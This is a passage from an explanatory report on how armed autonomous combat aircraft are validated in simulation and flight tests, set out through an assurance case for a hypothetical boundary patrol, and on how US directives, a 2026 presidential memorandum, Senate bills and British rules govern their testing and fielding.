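After a flight test, engineers can also compare the recordings with the simulator. Officials at the Air Force Research Laboratory say the X-62A's flights provide data for improving both the agents and the models of the aircraft they fly. General Dale White said the YFQ-44A's missile shot let the Air Force check its digital models against actual data.

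It helps to replay each flight in two ways. Engineers can give the simulator the commands the mission software issued in flight and see whether the simulated aircraft moves as the real one did. If it doesn't, the flight model is wrong. They can also give the software the sensor data from the flight and see whether it makes the same decisions. If it doesn't, the cause may be timing or a difference between computers. Rerunning the whole fight mixes the two problems, because once the simulated aircraft drifts from the real flight path, the software is responding to a different situation.

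The replays should be short. If the simulated aircraft's acceleration is too high by 0.5 m/s², its position will be off by about 6 metres after five seconds and 900 metres after a minute. By then nobody can tell which manoeuvre was simulated wrongly. Restarting the simulator from the recorded position every five seconds shows where in the flight the errors arise.

Suppose the replays show that the patrol aircraft takes 1.3 seconds to roll into a hard turn, instead of the 1 second in the model. With the wind behind it, it covers another 105 metres towards the edge of the box before it starts to turn. The runtime monitor must therefore also be corrected, to switch at 3.3 kilometres instead of 3.2. The engineers should then check the 1.3-second figure on flights they didn't use to find it, and rerun the simulated trials that depend on it.

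The recordings cover only what the aircraft did. Early flights are gentle, and the runtime monitor ends the most extreme manoeuvres, which are the ones where the flight model is most likely to be wrong. A model that matches 40 careful flights very well may still be poor when the aircraft is evading a missile. Testers can collect some of the missing data with planned manoeuvres at a safe height, far from the edge of the range.

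### DARPA's AIR programme

A model that matches its data well in one place and badly in another would be much more useful if its output showed where it was unreliable. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, a successor to ACE, seeks such models for beyond-visual-range combat with several aircraft on each side. The models are supposed to run fast, quantify their uncertainty and improve automatically as new data arrive. The programme also covers the software that would choose tactics for the group of aircraft.

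A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train many versions of it on slightly different samples of the same data. Their predictions vary more where there are fewer measurements. For a missile shot similar to those in the data, they might all predict a flight time between 39 and 41 seconds, while for a shot from an unusual height the predictions might range from 32 to 48 seconds.

Testers can estimate how much this uncertainty affects the result. Suppose they simulate 1,000 patrols with each of 100 versions of a missile model. The average success rate is 92%, which is above the pass mark, but the rates for individual versions range from 81% to 96%, and 30 versions fail. Chance accounts for only about 2 percentage points either way in each rate, so running more patrols won't show whether the aircraft passes, but measuring the real missile might. To decide what to measure, testers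 can look for what the 30 failing versions have in common.

The models therefore have to be fast. Simulating those 100,000 patrols at 30 seconds each would take five weeks on one process, and almost two years with models 20 times slower.

Flight tests let testers check whether a model's stated uncertainty is accurate. If the model gives a 90% range for each of 100 measurements, about 90 of the measurements should fall inside their ranges. If only 60 do, the model is overconfident and its ranges should be wider. This check works only for conditions that someone has flown. A hundred versions of a model trained on data without jamming may give nearly the same predictions for a jammed fight and all be wrong, because nothing in their data would make those predictions differ.

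## Deciding whether the evidence justifies fielding

By the time the patrol software has flown, its testers may have millions of simulated fights, a few dozen flights and a long list of faults they have fixed. An official deciding whether to put armed aircraft on the boundary needs to know how this evidence bears on the four claims. The usual tool is an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It sets out each claim, the argument for it, the evidence behind each step, and the doubt that remains.

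### An assurance case for the boundary patrol

Take the claim that the aircraft leave their box in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patrols. Counting clean simulated trials isn't enough, because the simulator may be wrong by more than that. A better argument is that the runtime monitor turns the aircraft back in time, whatever the mission software does. For that to be true, four things have to hold:

- The monitor's code does what its design says.
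- The aircraft needs no more room to turn than the monitor assumes.
- The aircraft knows its position to within half a kilometre.
- Nothing overrides the monitor, including the routine for evading missiles.

The claim is true only if all four supports hold. If the testers are 95% sure of each support and the doubts are independent, they can be about 81% sure of the claim. If the doubts aren't independent, that figure could be as low as 80%. To be 95% sure of the claim, they would need to be almost 99% sure of each support.

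The evidence is weakest for the aircraft's position, because the validation record covers only five minutes without GPS. The testers could collect more flight data, or the air force could order its aircraft home after five minutes without GPS. With that order, the evidence would no longer need to support continuing a patrol beyond five minutes without GPS, but an enemy could send the patrol home by jamming GPS for that long. The order also wouldn't protect against a false GPS signal, which the aircraft would treat as genuine.

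Here is the whole case in outline.

| Claim | What simulation alone supports | What needs flight data | What rests on supervision or limits on use | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the boundary | Which version does better, and which tactics beat it | Radar detection distances, missile flight times, effects of jamming | Patrols only where intruders are unlikely to fly low | The enemy's tactics and missile range |
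| Never shoots at the friendly fighter or the airliner | How often a swapped label leads to a shot | How often labels swap, and how often identification fails | The commander's check, and no launches near the airliner's route | A wrong label that also fools the commander |
| Stays in its airspace | How the software and monitor cope with wind, evasion and drift together | Roll time, turn radius, navigation error | Return home after five minutes without GPS | False GPS signals |
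| Holds fire when the link is lost | Whether the real message code obeys the three-second rule | The lengths and kinds of real link failures | Nothing | False messages that look valid |

Simulation comes closest to settling the claim about lost links, because testers can run the real code through every failure on the list. This matters because a commander can't supervise an aircraft that has lost its link.

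Human supervision matters most for the airliner. Suppose the software proposes a shot at it once in 1,000 patrols. The pass mark is 1 in 10,000, so the commander has to refuse at least nine of every ten such proposals. Testers can show real commanders 30 wrong proposals in a simulator. If they refuse all 30, the zero-failure formula supports a refusal rate of about 90%. But the Patriot crews' trust in their system suggests that people who have approved hundreds of correct proposals in a row look less carefully than people who expect trick questions. A commander who sees only the software's label for a track also cannot tell when it is wrong, so supervision adds little protection unless the commander has information the software lacks, such as a radar track from air traffic control.

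Limits on use work only for conditions the air force controls. It can keep the patrol away from airliner routes, but it can't stop an enemy from jamming. A rule against use under jamming would make sense only if the aircraft withdrew whenever jamming began, and an enemy would soon learn to jam first. The testers need data on how the aircraft performs under jamming before anyone can responsibly field this patrol against a capable opponent.

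### What US policy requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so an armed CCA must be tested even if a person chooses its targets. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt, and that it keeps to the time and area its commander intended. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour.

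The directive gives no failure rates. Under it, developers should reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". According to the directive, the safest weapon would never engage anything, but that is not the aim. The standard of evidence rises with the consequences of a mistake. This is reasonable, but the officials responsible for each aircraft still have to set a failure rate such as 1 in 10,000, and two programmes could comply with very different evidence.

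Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first round and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the second round, they check, among other things, that testing covered realistic conditions and enemy action, that operators can understand the controls and switch functions off, and that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

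"Fielding" here means operational use, which does not include tests, exercises or experiments. Units can therefore fly prototypes in exercises such as Emerald Flag without the second approval.

#### Which uses of a CCA need senior review

The directive's definitions depend on who selects the target. A person may select a single aircraft or a "specific target group", such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a model of aircraft is too general to count. The definitions apply to an armed CCA roughly as follows.

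| Use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot selects one aircraft, and the software chooses when to fire | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A pilot selects a flight of four fighters, and the software divides its missiles among them | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A pilot orders an attack on any fighter of a certain type in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| The software selects targets and fires unless a supervisor stops it | Autonomous | Yes |
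| The same, but only against missiles attacking the CCA | Autonomous, with an exemption for self-defence | No |

The exemption for self-defence covers supervised attacks on "materiel" targets to defend an uncrewed vehicle. The directive leaves the definition of materiel to a separate dictionary, and the term might include a crewed fighter, which is equipment with a person inside. If it does, much air combat could qualify as self-defence, since almost any opponent within missile range is a threat.

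The boundary patrol would not need senior review, because its commander approves every target. This exemption is based on how the air force intends to use the patrol, not on its reliability.

#### What triggers a new review

An aircraft with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review, so adding an autonomous mode to an exempt CCA through an update would make the review necessary. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved.

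Adding ground targets to an air-to-air CCA is clearly a new target set, and correcting a fuel gauge clearly isn't a substantial change to anything on the list. Retraining the policy on the same missions is harder to classify. It may change every weight in the network but leave the structure identical, and developers who want to avoid a review can call it the same algorithm. Measuring how the two versions behave would be a better guide than the name. If the retrained version fires at noticeably different distances, or flies at altitudes the old one avoided, it is a different weapon from the one officials approved.

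### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one, though an unpublished revision may exist.

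The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, but demands rigorous testing. It distinguishes reliability, which is performing as required under given conditions, from robustness, which also covers conditions the designers did not intend. A patrol that holds the boundary in 92% of ordinary trials and 62% of those with jamming may be reliable without being robust. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods to the White House. These methods could eventually supply some of the detail missing from the directive, though the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate".

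People disagree about what the revision should change. CSIS wants the definition of a weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even when a separate system delivers the missile. This would matter for a CCA that receives its tracks and target recommendations from another company's ground software. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that his team wrote it to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

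The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and explicitly provides for approving weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but that isn't in the text.

### The Senate's proposals

The Pentagon can easily change a directive, so several senators want to put its requirements into law. The most detailed proposal is the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would require a review before prototyping and another before fielding, and it would cover AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons. The boundary patrol's learned software would probably fall under the bill, even though the patrol isn't subject to the directive's senior review.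 The bill's review would be lighter than the directive's, with one under secretary deciding and the vice chairman consulted before fielding.

Each verification would last three years and extend to "substantially similar" variants. With monthly updates, one verification could cover 36 versions of the software, if officials judge each version similar enough. The bill does separately require testing after changes to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features.

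The bill's exemptions are broader than the directive's in one respect. A weapon that the directive exempts from senior review must still meet its testing rules. The bill would also exempt supervised weapons for defending uncrewed vehicles from its new testing duties, although the directive's testing rules would still apply to them. Another exemption would cover weapons without continuous human monitoring, if the defense secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. Most of the evidence for such a finding would have to come from simulation, and the result would depend heavily on how well the simulated supervisor performed.

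The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bill into its June draft of the annual defence policy act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also requires records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft includes parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who had introduced *S. 4682* (2026) on human judgment in the use of force. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff, *S. 4697* (2026), would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

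None of this is law yet. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9. A vote to bring the draft to the Senate floor failed on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to POGO (2026). Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, which still differ, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

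### Britain's rules

States have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon for international talks (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so national rules are hard to compare in detail. Britain's military aviation rules rely more openly on the assurance case. They require a safety case for each type of military aircraft, and the people responsible for the aircraft must keep that case up to date throughout the aircraft's life. If a CCA update undermined part of the safety case, they would have to revise it, whether or not the update changed the aircraft's category.

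The British defence ministry's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither specifies how many seconds a commander should get to decide, or what the commander must be able to see. Britain is a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States isn't, but its directive requires legal reviews as a matter of policy.

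### Retesting after a software update

Directive 3000.09 requires further testing of any change made to a weapon after its first operational tests, with simulation "whenever feasible". Testers have to identify new operating states, such as a new mode for evading missiles, and test the weapon's behaviour in each. If the change affects how the weapon can move from one state to another, the whole system may need new operational tests.

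These rules suit hand-written software. If an update lets a state machine go from "link lost" to "engage", an engineer can find the new transition by reading the code. A learned policy may have no listed states, so retraining can change when it turns, climbs or proposes a shot without adding a state for testers to notice.

What testers can reuse after retraining depends on what each piece of evidence was about.

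| Evidence | After retraining the mission software |
|---|---|
| Validated models of the radar and missiles | Reuse, if the new version stays within the validated conditions |
| Flight data on how the aircraft turns and rolls | Reuse |
| Verification of the runtime monitor | Reuse, if the monitor and its inputs haven't changed |
| Scenarios and search methods | Run them again, with new scenarios added |
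| Success rates and counts of prohibited events | Discard and measure again |
| Decision times on the aircraft's computer | Measure again |
| Commanders' response times and errors | Reuse only if the new version asks for approval about as often, in similar situations |

Much more of the earlier test evidence still applies after a small change to a hand-written rule than after retraining. Testers can run the old and new versions through the same 30,000 scenarios with the same random numbers. If the two versions make identical decisions in 29,700 of them, those fights end the same way, and testers can study the 300 that differ. After retraining, nearly every fight is likely to differ in some detail, so this comparison saves little work.

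The tests also take very different amounts of time. On 1,000 processes, 30,000 simulated patrols of 30 seconds each take 15 minutes. A single hardware rig needs a week for 500 patrols, and 20 live fights, at one per working day, take about a month. An air force that updates its software monthly can repeat all the fast simulations for every version, but hardly any of the flying. It will therefore rely more on simulation with each update, while the new versions differ more and more from the version tested in flight.

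Testers at least need to know when an update has happened. The presidential memorandum bars companies from materially modifying an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should stop a supplier from quietly replacing the CCA software version that passed testing.

### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon is trying to move faster in several areas. Its guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo already sets near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

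Advocates of speed want operators to use new aircraft early and developers to update them often. Their best argument is that delay also endangers crews, who fight with the old version and its known faults while a better one waits for approval, or fly missions themselves that an uncrewed aircraft could have flown. An enemy may also change its tactics in the meantime, as India did within three days of its losses in May 2025. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date in six months.

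Supporters of earlier fielding can also point to cases in which using a weapon revealed more than formal tests did. Exercises with real crews exposed the Patriot's trouble in identifying aircraft, and combat exposed problems with the Sparrow missile. The F-35's simulator delayed its formal tests for years, and by the time they ended, the Pentagon had already bought hundreds of aircraft. It is fair to question the value of waiting for a verdict that arrives too late to affect purchases.

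One argument for independent operational testing is that the company that builds an aircraft and the office that buys it both want it to pass, and either can settle on easy scenarios without being dishonest. The Air Force tested the F-4C itself and reached a mildly favourable verdict on almost no evidence, while the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, publicly reported the shortcomings of the F-35's simulator. Early use is also a poor way to find rare failures, because operators may fly for a year without meeting the combination of tracks and messages that leads to a shot at an airliner, and the whole fleet would share the fault.

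Supporters of independent testing worry about the office's capacity. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size, on the grounds that it duplicated other work. The Arms Control Association says that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The House's December text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the office's deputy directors and annual reports, and on an alternative test pathway for selected programmes. Some duplication is plausible, since the services have their own test organisations, but those organisations belong to the services that are buying the aircraft.

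Both sides argue from individual cases, which can't show how many faults independent testing catches per month of delay. It is also too early to tell whether the staff cuts have let a serious fault through, and classified test reports would make that hard for outsiders to discover.

Frequent updates limit how much evidence early use can provide about any one version of the software. If 100 aircraft each fly once a week, they make about 400 flights in four weeks. If none goes wrong, the zero-failure formula supports an upper limit of about 0.7% on that version's failure rate. The count starts again when the software is updated. A year of failure-free flights with the same software would bring the limit below 0.1%, but its known weaknesses would remain for that year.

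The two approaches can coexist if the air force treats the claims differently. It could frequently update the tactics for holding the boundary and learn from operators which ones work, since a tactic that fails will usually show up within a few dozen fights. The rules on holding fire and staying in the box should go in separate software that rarely changes, so that evidence about them accumulates across updates. The risk of shots at airliners is harder to isolate, because it depends on tracking software that developers will want to keep improving. Each new version of that software needs to be tested on scenarios its developers haven't seen, written by testers who don't answer to the programme. Near misses recorded in the Senate committee's repository would supply some of these scenarios.
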